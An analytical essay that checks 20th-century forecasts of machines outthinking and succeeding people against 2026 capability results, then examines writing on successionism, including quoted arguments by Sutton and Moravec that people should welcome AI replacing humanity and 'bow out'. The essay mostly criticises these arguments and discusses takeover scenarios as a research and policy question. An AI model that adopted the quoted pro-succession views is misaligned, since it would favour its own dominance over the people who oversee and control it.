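### Jastrow's computers and Jastrow's neighbors

At the rate Jastrow gave in Time, computers would have become a million times more powerful between 1978 and 2026. The fastest ones improved far more, by a factor of roughly ten billion in 48 years, or about tenfold every five years. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer first delivered in 1976, had a peak speed of about 160 million calculations a second. El Capitan, which became the world's fastest in 2024, performs about 1.7 billion billion.

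Some of that gain came from spending more money. El Capitan cost about $600 million and a Cray-1 about $8 million, so the gain per dollar was about 140 million times before inflation, or tenfold every six years. The number of transistors on a piece of silicon grew more slowly. Intel's 8086 chip had about 29,000 in 1978, and each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has about 104 billion. That is a tenfold increase about every seven years, which matches the figure in Afflictor's excerpts from the Penthouse interview.

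Jastrow got the rate of growth about right even though he was wrong about the technology. He expected the computers of the 1980s to use bubble memories, which store data as tiny magnetic regions, and Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches that work only at very low temperatures. Bubble memory went on sale, but cheaper chips and disks soon replaced it. IBM gave up on building a Josephson computer in 1983. Engineers kept up the growth mainly by shrinking the components on ordinary chips.

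By Jastrow's estimate, slow hardware can't explain why machines failed to match human reasoning in the 1990s. His dates imply that the brain was about a hundred times as powerful as a leading computer of 1978, and supercomputers had closed that gap by about 1990. Farmer and Belin put the brain at a trillion bits a second. A single graphics chip passed that rate in about 2008, but the only result was better graphics. Either the brain does far more computing than these estimates allowed, or raw power was never enough without the right software, and both are probably true to some extent.

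The narrow, Ph.D.-like machines that Jastrow expected by 2000 also came late, by about a quarter of a century. No computer in 2000 could write a competent undergraduate essay. His description fits the AI systems of 2026 fairly well, though they are much broader than he expected.

His other dated forecast was that people would receive a message from the stars within 15 or 20 years. None has arrived. This was a weaker test than it sounded, because a reply to our broadcasts must also travel back at the speed of light. *I Love Lucy*, one of the programs he mentioned in Time, first aired in 1951, so a reply to it by 1998 could have come only from within 23.5 light-years. The broadcasts had traveled 27 light-years by 1978, but if the fifty or so sunlike stars within that distance were evenly distributed, only about 33 were close enough to answer in time. By 2026 the limit had grown to 37.5 light-years,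 which still covers only a tiny region. Perhaps nobody lives there, or perhaps nobody there can detect the broadcasts. In either case, the lack of a message is no evidence about whether older civilizations are made of silicon.

### The Fredkin Prize

Fredkin left no dated forecast, but he offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a world chess champion. Peterson (1997), reporting for Science News, dates the prize to 1980, and so does the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. Wright, who talked to Fredkin for his 1988 profile, says it was founded more than ten years before that. Fredkin may have promised the money some time before Carnegie Mellon University began running the competition.

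The competition also had smaller, intermediate prizes. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the first, of $5,000, went to Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs. In 1983 Belle became the first program to earn the United States Chess Federation's master title.

The second prize, of $10,000, required a computer to perform at a rating above 2500, about grandmaster level, over 25 consecutive games. A team of Carnegie Mellon students entered Deep Thought. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that it tied for second among more than twenty masters in May 1988. In August it tied for only eighteenth at the U.S. Open, where hardware and software bugs hurt its play, but it still beat Igor Ivanov, who was about as strong as an average grandmaster. That December one of the students, Feng-hsiung Hsu, announced in a message included in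 a computer chess digest (Nagle and Hsu, 1988) that Deep Thought had met the condition with a performance rating of about 2660. It received the prize in 1989.

When Wright's profile appeared in 1988, nobody had won the main chess prize, and Fredkin hoped it would be raised to $1 million. It was still $100,000 in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match. Hsu and Murray Campbell, who had both worked on Deep Thought as students, split the prize with their IBM colleague Joseph Hoane. The worldwide debate about man and machine had surprised all three, and Hsu told people to remember "that a computer is a tool."

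Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and Kasparov perhaps two. He nearly matched it while examining a hundred-millionth as many positions, so he must have been doing something that Deep Blue wasn't. Early programmers had tried to copy the way people play, using rules of thumb about which moves deserve attention, but Peterson explains that they could never supply enough knowledge to prevent big mistakes. Checking every move worked better, and it improved as computers got faster. Hans Berliner, who had built chess machines, concluded that brute force is practical.

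That lesson gives some support to Jastrow, who thought that a machine with enough circuits would be able to think. But it comes from chess, which has fixed rules, a small board and a clear winner. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, explain its moves or help someone choose a school. Many people had treated chess as a measure of intelligence because humans seemed to need a lot of intelligence to play it very well, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could do so without that intelligence. The former U.S. champion Patrick Wolff told Peterson that machines could now do in other ways some things that had once required human intelligence, and he wondered how many such things there were.

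In 1997 the best Go program was still far below championship level, and neural networks, which learn from examples or practice, had mostly disappointed at games without dice. They had done better at backgammon, which Gerald Tesauro's program had learned to play very well by playing against itself. Networks trained partly by self-play beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, and a year later a single program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play. This was a step toward generality, since engineers no longer had to build in expert knowledge for each game, but AlphaZero was still far from a machine that could do a variety of jobs.

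Chess also became a small test of Jastrow's claim that the partnership between people and computers would not last. Matthew Ginsberg, who wrote a bridge program, told Peterson that people were good at patterns and machines at searching, so together they could solve problems that neither could solve alone. Vinge had already proposed letting mixed teams into chess tournaments. Kasparov tried the idea in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little, so Jastrow was right about chess, at least when it comes to choosing moves.

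### Minsky's chips and life spans

Minsky calculated that a person could learn about three billion bits in a century and expected one chip to hold that much in "a decade or so". Manufacturers were making flash-memory chips of four billion bits by about 2005. The best now hold a trillion or more, enough for over 300 lifetimes. Minsky also thought a package the size of a pea could someday store a hundred trillion bits, one for each synapse in the brain. A two-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail holds 16 trillion, so storing a hundred trillion would take seven cards, with a combined volume of about four peas.

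The forecast about the chip came true without bringing anyone closer to living in a computer.

He stated that survival curves end near 115 years, but Jeanne Calment of Arles, France, was already 119 when the article appeared in October 1994. She died in 1997 at 122. A few researchers have argued that her daughter had taken over her identity, but most specialists accept her age. Still, nobody since has reached 120, and only several dozen people on record have passed 115, so medicine has not raised the maximum lifespan much.

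The technologies that Minsky's forecast most depended on do not exist. No one has built a general-purpose machine that assembles things atom by atom, let alone one that copies itself in a week, and no one has replaced a brain. Surgeons can implant electrodes that let some paralyzed people move a cursor or produce speech, but the implants have hundreds or thousands of electrodes, far fewer than the millions he imagined. He spoke only of "decades to come", so he could still turn out to be right.

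The order of events already matters for Minsky's argument, because his best reasons for welcoming the change applied to people who replaced parts of their own bodies. The machines that have arrived are separate and were never part of anyone's body. If these are mind children, they came before the implants, and their existence alone does not give old people with failing memories the benefits Minsky promised them.

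### What AI could do in late 2026

In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. There was also computer-checked progress that autumn on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve either problem.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on METR's largely software tasks this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the paper, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder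 tasks with checkable answers. Jastrow described tenfold growth over eight years, but in the power of computers rather than the length of tasks they could complete.

The models did worse on tasks where a computer could not check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This is partly because companies train models by trial and error, which works well when a computer can mark each attempt, as in mathematics and programming, but is harder to use on questions such as which line of research to pursue.

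Tasks in a real company also seem to be messier than those in a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own work to examine the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the figure inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If he is right, 27 hours is a poor guide to how long a model can work alone on a real job.

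*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less there than with text. The exam was built from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong, so it understates how well models handle easy questions in general.

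Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. It can still succeed if it detects and corrects its mistakes, as people do. But *TuringSpace* (2026), a test in which models solve spatial puzzles on a screen, found that they often misread the results of their own actions. They misjudged what was in the picture, especially how far away things were, although their clicks landed on the intended targets. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153.

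Two other tests from the same month gave mixed results on how well machines see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contained 2,876 visual questions. On 16% of them, all eight of the models first tested were wrong in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities measured but trailed another model in color perception. In *FlowBench* (2026), the best models beat people on questions about where things are in a scene after a movement. On those that required judging whether objects were near each other, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%, although the models and people answered different sets of questions. People often gave the answer that had been correct before anything moved.

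It is hard to say whether machines have become "more intelligent than humans" overall, because there is no reason to expect a machine's abilities to improve together as a person's tend to. In late 2026 machines are far better than nearly everyone at proving theorems, but worse than most people at some things that children can do.

### Vinge's open window

Nothing in 2005 came close to greater-than-human intelligence, so Vinge was right about the early limit of his range. The later limit, 2030, is still four years away. His abstract set a tighter deadline of thirty years from March 1993. That passed in 2023, when AI could write fluent essays but made elementary mistakes in arithmetic. The forecast in the abstract seems to have been a few years early, if it proves right at all.

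Vinge expected that if the Singularity was not coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate hardware design. The clock speeds of ordinary processors, which had risen for decades, have hardly increased since about 2005. But manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing. The overall leveling off that would have counted against his forecast never really appeared, which is mild evidence in his favor.

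The sign of success he cared about most was runaway progress, in which machines help build better machines. METR's evaluators, who had unusual access to the AI company Anthropic, looked for this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one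 way.

A doubling in the pace of progress could be the start of the runaway that Vinge described, which might transform the world in a month or two, or even a day or two, but it could also come from a single large improvement in tools. If AI assistants make researchers twice as productive and then get no better at helping, progress stays at twice the old speed. An intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising, and a single comparison between two periods can't show whether it will.

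### Surpassing people and succeeding them

Machines have surpassed people at many intellectual tasks, as some forecasters expected when many sensible people thought it impossible. But succession would require machines to become either the most capable form of intelligence overall or the dominant one. Test results are mixed, so it is unsettled whether machines are the most capable. They have not become dominant, since people still build the data centers, supply the electricity, and decide which models to train and when to switch them off.

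Even if Jastrow was right that computers would outthink people at hard problems, it doesn't follow that they would replace people. Kemeny, whose idea of a partnership between people and computers Jastrow dismissed as temporary, also expected computers to become enormously useful. Turing thought people might keep a superior machine subservient by cutting the power. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is just as likely if the partnership lasts as if the machines take over, so it isn't evidence for either outcome.

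As an illustration, suppose that in 1978 a reader thought there was a 50% chance that machines would never match people at difficult intellectual work, a 30% chance that they would and people would stay in charge, and a 20% chance that they would and then take over. By 2026 she has ruled out the first possibility. If she has learned nothing that favors either of the others, their chances are now 60% and 40%. Her estimate of the chance of succession has doubled, so she should take the subject more seriously than she did. But she still thinks it more likely that people will stay in charge, by the same ratio of three to two as before.

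She would need a different kind of evidence to shift that ratio. It would be strong evidence for succession if machines could run power stations and chip factories without human workers, or if governments handed decisions to machines and then found that they couldn't take them back. It would be evidence against succession if people kept control of machines that were clearly better than them at nearly everything. People still run the chess federations after almost thirty years of computers beating the best players, which is somewhat encouraging, but no chess program was ever able to take control of them.

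None of these outcomes is evidence about whether succession would be good. A forecaster's record helps us judge how far to trust their next forecast, but not whether to share their preferences. Jastrow's dates were wrong, for example, but that doesn't show that the world he looked forward to would have been a bad one.

Jastrow hoped that silicon beings would understand the universe better than people do. That was a guess in 1978, but the machine proofs of 2026 make it easier to believe. He never considered whether such understanding would be worth much if no people were left to share it. That is a judgment of value, and events such as advances in theorem proving can at most supply facts for it.

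## How later writers have read these statements

Later writers have mostly been more interested in what the forecasters wanted than in whether they were right. Several found a religious hope in these forecasts about circuits and growth rates.

### Roszak and the mortal flesh

Theodore Roszak, a historian of the 1960s counterculture, called Jastrow's vision of a scientist living inside a computer "high tech Manicheanism" in afterthoughts he added in 2000 to a 1985 lecture. Manicheanism was an ancient religion that held spirit to be good and matter evil. Roszak traced the wish to free reason from the body back to Pythagoras and Plato, who found something eternal in mathematics, and then forward to Descartes, who separated mind from matter. In his view, Jastrow took Descartes to a literal extreme, in which a person is nothing more than a thinking brain and so survives when a computer simulates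 that brain.

Jastrow's wording supports about half of this reading. He wrote of a mind "liberated from the weakness of the mortal flesh" that could live forever, which plainly expresses a wish to escape death. The words "liberated", "weakness" and "mature" all convey approval of mind transfer, so Roszak was right that Jastrow was endorsing it as well as predicting it.

Roszak summed up Jastrow's idea of transferring a mind into a machine as deleting the body, even though he had quoted Jastrow's statement that "the machine is its body". Jastrow was describing the exchange of one body for a more durable one. He called flesh weak, not evil, and the passage doesn't mention the "messy bodily intimacies of sex" that Roszak thought people drawn to the idea wanted to avoid. Jastrow also didn't limit the person to cold reasoning, since the "contents of his mind" could include the scientist's love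 for his wife as well as his mathematics.

Roszak was right that Jastrow's argument depends entirely on the assumption that "mind is the essence of being", which Jastrow stated without defending. But Roszak showed only that the assumption is old, which doesn't make it false.

Roszak was less careful with Vinge, whose prediction he read as a hope. He quoted Vinge's remark to Wired that machines smarter than any human would mean "the end of the human race within the animal kingdom", and offered it as an example of the magazine's enthusiasm for silicon immortality. But Vinge did not mention immortality in the remark, and he had written two years earlier that he dreaded what might follow.

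### Noble's religion of technology

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian of technology David Noble argued that Western technology and Christianity had developed together, and he meant this as history, not as a comparison. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, an essay on the blog The Frailest Thing, summarizes his chapter on artificial intelligence, "The Immortal Mind". According to the essay, Noble found that AI researchers had often pursued a godlike, disembodied intelligence as a step toward personal immortality, and he saw signs of this in Turing, Shannon, Fredkin, Minsky and Moravec, among others.

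This fits Minsky, who told Discover that people should get rid of death, but it fits Fredkin badly. According to the blog, Fredkin taught courses at MIT and Stanford on "saving the world" and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace and harmony. That hope is utopian, but it is for living people. *Of God and the Machine*, the Los Angeles Times' 1998 review of Noble's book, mentions that Fredkin built a fortress in the Caribbean to survive a nuclear war. Building a shelter certainly shows a fear of death, but Fredkin was trying to keep the body he had.

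The blogger noticed that the researchers alternated between the thrill of creating nonhuman minds and the thrill of living forever, and called the mixture "Frankenstein meets Faust". Noble's explanation, a longing for immortality, accounts only for the second, because building a separate machine that outlives you doesn't keep you alive. It therefore doesn't explain Fredkin's prediction that machines would find people dull, or Shannon's remark that people would build longer-lasting machines and stop being useful.

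Another reviewer, writing in *In Trust* ("Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan"), thought that Noble sometimes strained to fit everything into his pattern. The reviewer also quoted his phrase "unspoken otherworldly aspirations". Nobody can check an unspoken aspiration against what the person said, so a historian can find one almost anywhere.

Noble also charged the technologists with "blithe disregard" for the harm their work might do. Some no doubt deserved the charge, but Fredkin had asked for more care over safety, and Minsky had warned in 1984 that careless design could lead machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

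### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, listed three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. He found the same features in popular books on robotics. In a later article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he named Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the principal authors and listed Minsky's 1994 article among the supporting texts.

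Minsky's article has two of the three features. He complained that bodies wear out and that people learn slowly, and he wanted replacements for both body and brain. The third feature, a heaven, is almost absent. He left most of the questions about mind children open rather than describing a paradise.

Geraci also cited Minsky's article as expressing the belief that history is moving inexorably toward a moment when machines very rapidly overtake people and minds become transferable. This overstates Minsky's position. He was confident that robots would inherit the Earth, but he gave no date and described people replacing their brains a part at a time. The charge of dualism, the belief that mind and body are separate things, also needs qualifying. Minsky dismissed the idea of souls. He thought a mind was something a brain does, and concluded that other machinery could do it too.

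Geraci wrote that the Apocalyptic AI authors consider the change morally good as well as inevitable. He cited Moravec and Hugo de Garis, a researcher who wrote about godlike machines, but not Minsky. A reader could easily miss that and assume the sentence describes everyone in the group. Minsky did approve of succession, but the evidence for that is in his own last paragraph.

Geraci tried to measure how far these ideas had spread. He publicized a survey through a robotics website and elsewhere, and 30 percent of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, usually by Moravec or Kurzweil. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims before.

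### A religious hope and a sound forecast

None of this shows that the forecasts were wrong. Geraci was studying the influence of the promises, which he said matter "whether or not they are plausible", so he did not need to settle whether they were true. A forecaster who wants an outcome may also have good evidence that it will happen, and wanting it does not weaken that evidence.

A forecaster's longing for an outcome is a reason for readers to check the evidence themselves, even though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. People who want something very much tend to overrate the evidence for it and to expect it within their lifetimes. The religious reading of these forecasts therefore helps show which ones most need checking. It applies best to mind transfer, which offers the forecaster something like salvation and had the least evidence behind it. It applies much less to the forecast that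 machines would outthink people, because Turing, Good and Vinge, who made that forecast, described it as a danger.

Geraci's comparison with Japan also suggests that someone could accept the forecast, including everything Jastrow said about circuits, without hoping to live inside a computer. Some Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots with Shinto rites, and workers gave the machines flowers. Geraci thought that Shinto and Buddhism had helped people to welcome robots without any promise of escape from the body.

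### Torres and the vocabulary of extinction

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres classifies people by their views on human extinction. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) reports the terms Torres used in a series of articles that year. Pro-extinctionism is the view that machines or other "posthumans" should replace our species. Extinction neutralism is the view that our species' survival doesn't much matter once posthumans exist. The series covers Moravec, Kurzweil, the Google co-founder Larry Page and others who are mostly still active. Torres does not classify Jastrow, Fredkin or Minsky in two other 2025 articles, Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* and *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025).

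Both terms describe judgments of value, so neither applies to someone just for predicting succession. Torres clearly explains the difference between describing and recommending in Truthdig, but near the end of the same article writes of "a pro-extinctionist stance that claims our species' days are numbered". That claim is only a prediction. By that wording, a doctor who expected a plague to kill everyone would be a pro-extinctionist, and so would Vinge.

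Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. These terms are awkward to apply to Minsky's suggestion that people replace their brains. If everybody did so, the result would be terminal extinction, yet nobody would have died if he was right about personal identity.

Torres argues that a person can't survive by uploading, because a program, unlike a self, can be in two places at once. If two copies were both you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. The argument shows that two copies can't both be you. This is a real difficulty for Jastrow's scientist, but it doesn't obviously apply to a woman who receives one implant after another and is never in two places.

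The label is also less damning than it sounds, by Torres's own standards. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), an article for bioethicists, defends, with some qualifications, what Torres calls an equivalence view. On this view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so the disappearance of the species would not be bad if everyone freely became a machine and nobody died early.

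People who hold a "further-loss" view also count what would be missing after humanity is gone. Torres's examples include unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Minsky's wish to treat the sciences as valuable in themselves fits this view, though it can also be a reason to favor successors.

Torres is most helpful on the word "humanity", which some philosophers use to cover any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, including artificial ones. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction would be terrible even if one of them is happy for machines to replace everyone now alive. Minsky's "they will be our children" invites this confusion. Readers will take it to mean that humanity survives, or only that it has heirs, depending on whether they count the children as human.

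### Who cites them now

Moravec is the clearest link between the older forecasts and today's successionism, the view that replacement by AI would be acceptable or good. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, gave a talk called "AI succession" in Shanghai in 2023. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) attacks Sutton as a "collaborationist" and quotes him as telling people in the talk to give the machines every advantage and "to bow out when we can no longer contribute".

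Those words appear to be Moravec's, since they closely match a passage in his book *Robot* (1999) that Sutton seems to have been quoting with approval. If so, Moravec had already made the recommendation, and Sutton didn't have to derive it from a prediction. The passage also goes further than Moravec's picture of people in comfortable retirement, since bowing out suggests leaving.

The quotations differ in one important word. The machines "would" displace us from existence in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, but "could" in Truthdig.

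Sutton also quoted Turing in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, while arguing that AI should learn from experience instead of imitating what people say. The quotation is apt because Turing had wanted a machine that could learn this way, but Sutton wasn't citing him as a supporter of succession.

Other later statements resemble the earlier forecasts without showing that the speakers drew on them. Sutton told The Wall Street Journal that AIs are unlike other inventions because they are analogous to children, according to an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. That sounds like Minsky, but it also sounds like Moravec, and people have long compared their creations to children. Page reportedly called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, which is close to what Jastrow said in Penthouse. Neither man credits a predecessor in these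 quotations, and two people who think of evolution as a series of steps will naturally both talk about the next one.

Writers on the recent movement also tend to pick recent examples. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes successionist ideas as gaining momentum "in recent years". Its examples are Daniel Faggella, who wants AI to become a "worthy successor" to humanity, and a short-lived attempt in 2015 to found a religion that would worship an AI. Jastrow, Fredkin and Minsky may have influenced some of these people, but showing this would require a citation, a letter or a recollection, not just a shared metaphor.

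### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), Sutton suggests that one can see AI as an inevitable stage in the universe's history, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. With that phrase, he moves from prediction to endorsement on the basis of inevitability alone. He has also given other reasons. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good", and he has asked why anyone would want greater beings kept subservient.

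The argument behind those words is better than they suggest. If machines are going to succeed humanity whatever anyone does, resistance uses up effort that could have gone into making the change gentler. Villagers on an eroding cliff would make the same mistake if they spent all their money on sea walls that were bound to fail and had none left to move their houses. Resistance may also do harm. Careful researchers would be the most likely to obey a ban, which would leave the work to careless ones, and machines that developed under human hostility might return it.

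Truthdig quotes Sutton as saying that people should not resist succession, "but embrace and prepare for it". If succession is inevitable, that is a good reason to prepare for it, but people can prepare for something without welcoming it. Sutton's case for embracing succession depends on his separate claim that the outcome will be good, which would be a reason to embrace it even if it were avoidable.

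A friendly attitude might still be useful if machines treat people better for having been treated well. That would be a reason to be polite to them, but not to think that their taking over would be good.

The argument also depends on succession being inevitable, which is much harder to show than those who assert it tend to admit. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that technological development will eventually produce every important capability it could produce. The conjecture applies only if development efforts do not effectively cease, and it is only about capabilities, not what people do with them. For over sixty years, governments have been able to destroy most of the world's large cities and have not done so. People could likewise learn how to build a machine that could rule them and decide not to build it, or build it and not give it power.

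A commenter in *Alignment and succession*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, offers a more practical reason for expecting succession. Even if somebody proved that humans ought to stay in charge, the founders and employees of AI companies might ignore the proof to protect their businesses. If everyone pursues their own desires, researchers will get their powerful machines, which will then achieve their own goals. This forecast is quite plausible, but it assumes that nobody stops the companies, and governments often stop companies from doing profitable things.

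The advice to give the machines "every advantage" is odd in the same way as Farmer and Belin's call to set something inevitable in motion. It is pointless unless following it would affect when or how machines succeed us, and in that case withholding some of those advantages would also have an effect.

Even when an outcome is certain, people may still have choices about when and how it happens. Everyone dies, but it matters whether a person dies at 30 or at 90, and whether in pain. If succession were certain but people could choose whether it came in 20 years or in 120, the delay would let several generations live in a world that humans still run and give researchers another century to learn how to make machines that treat people well. The Frailest Thing calls the habit of overlooking such choices the "Borg Complex", after the *Star Trek* villains who announce that resistance is futile.
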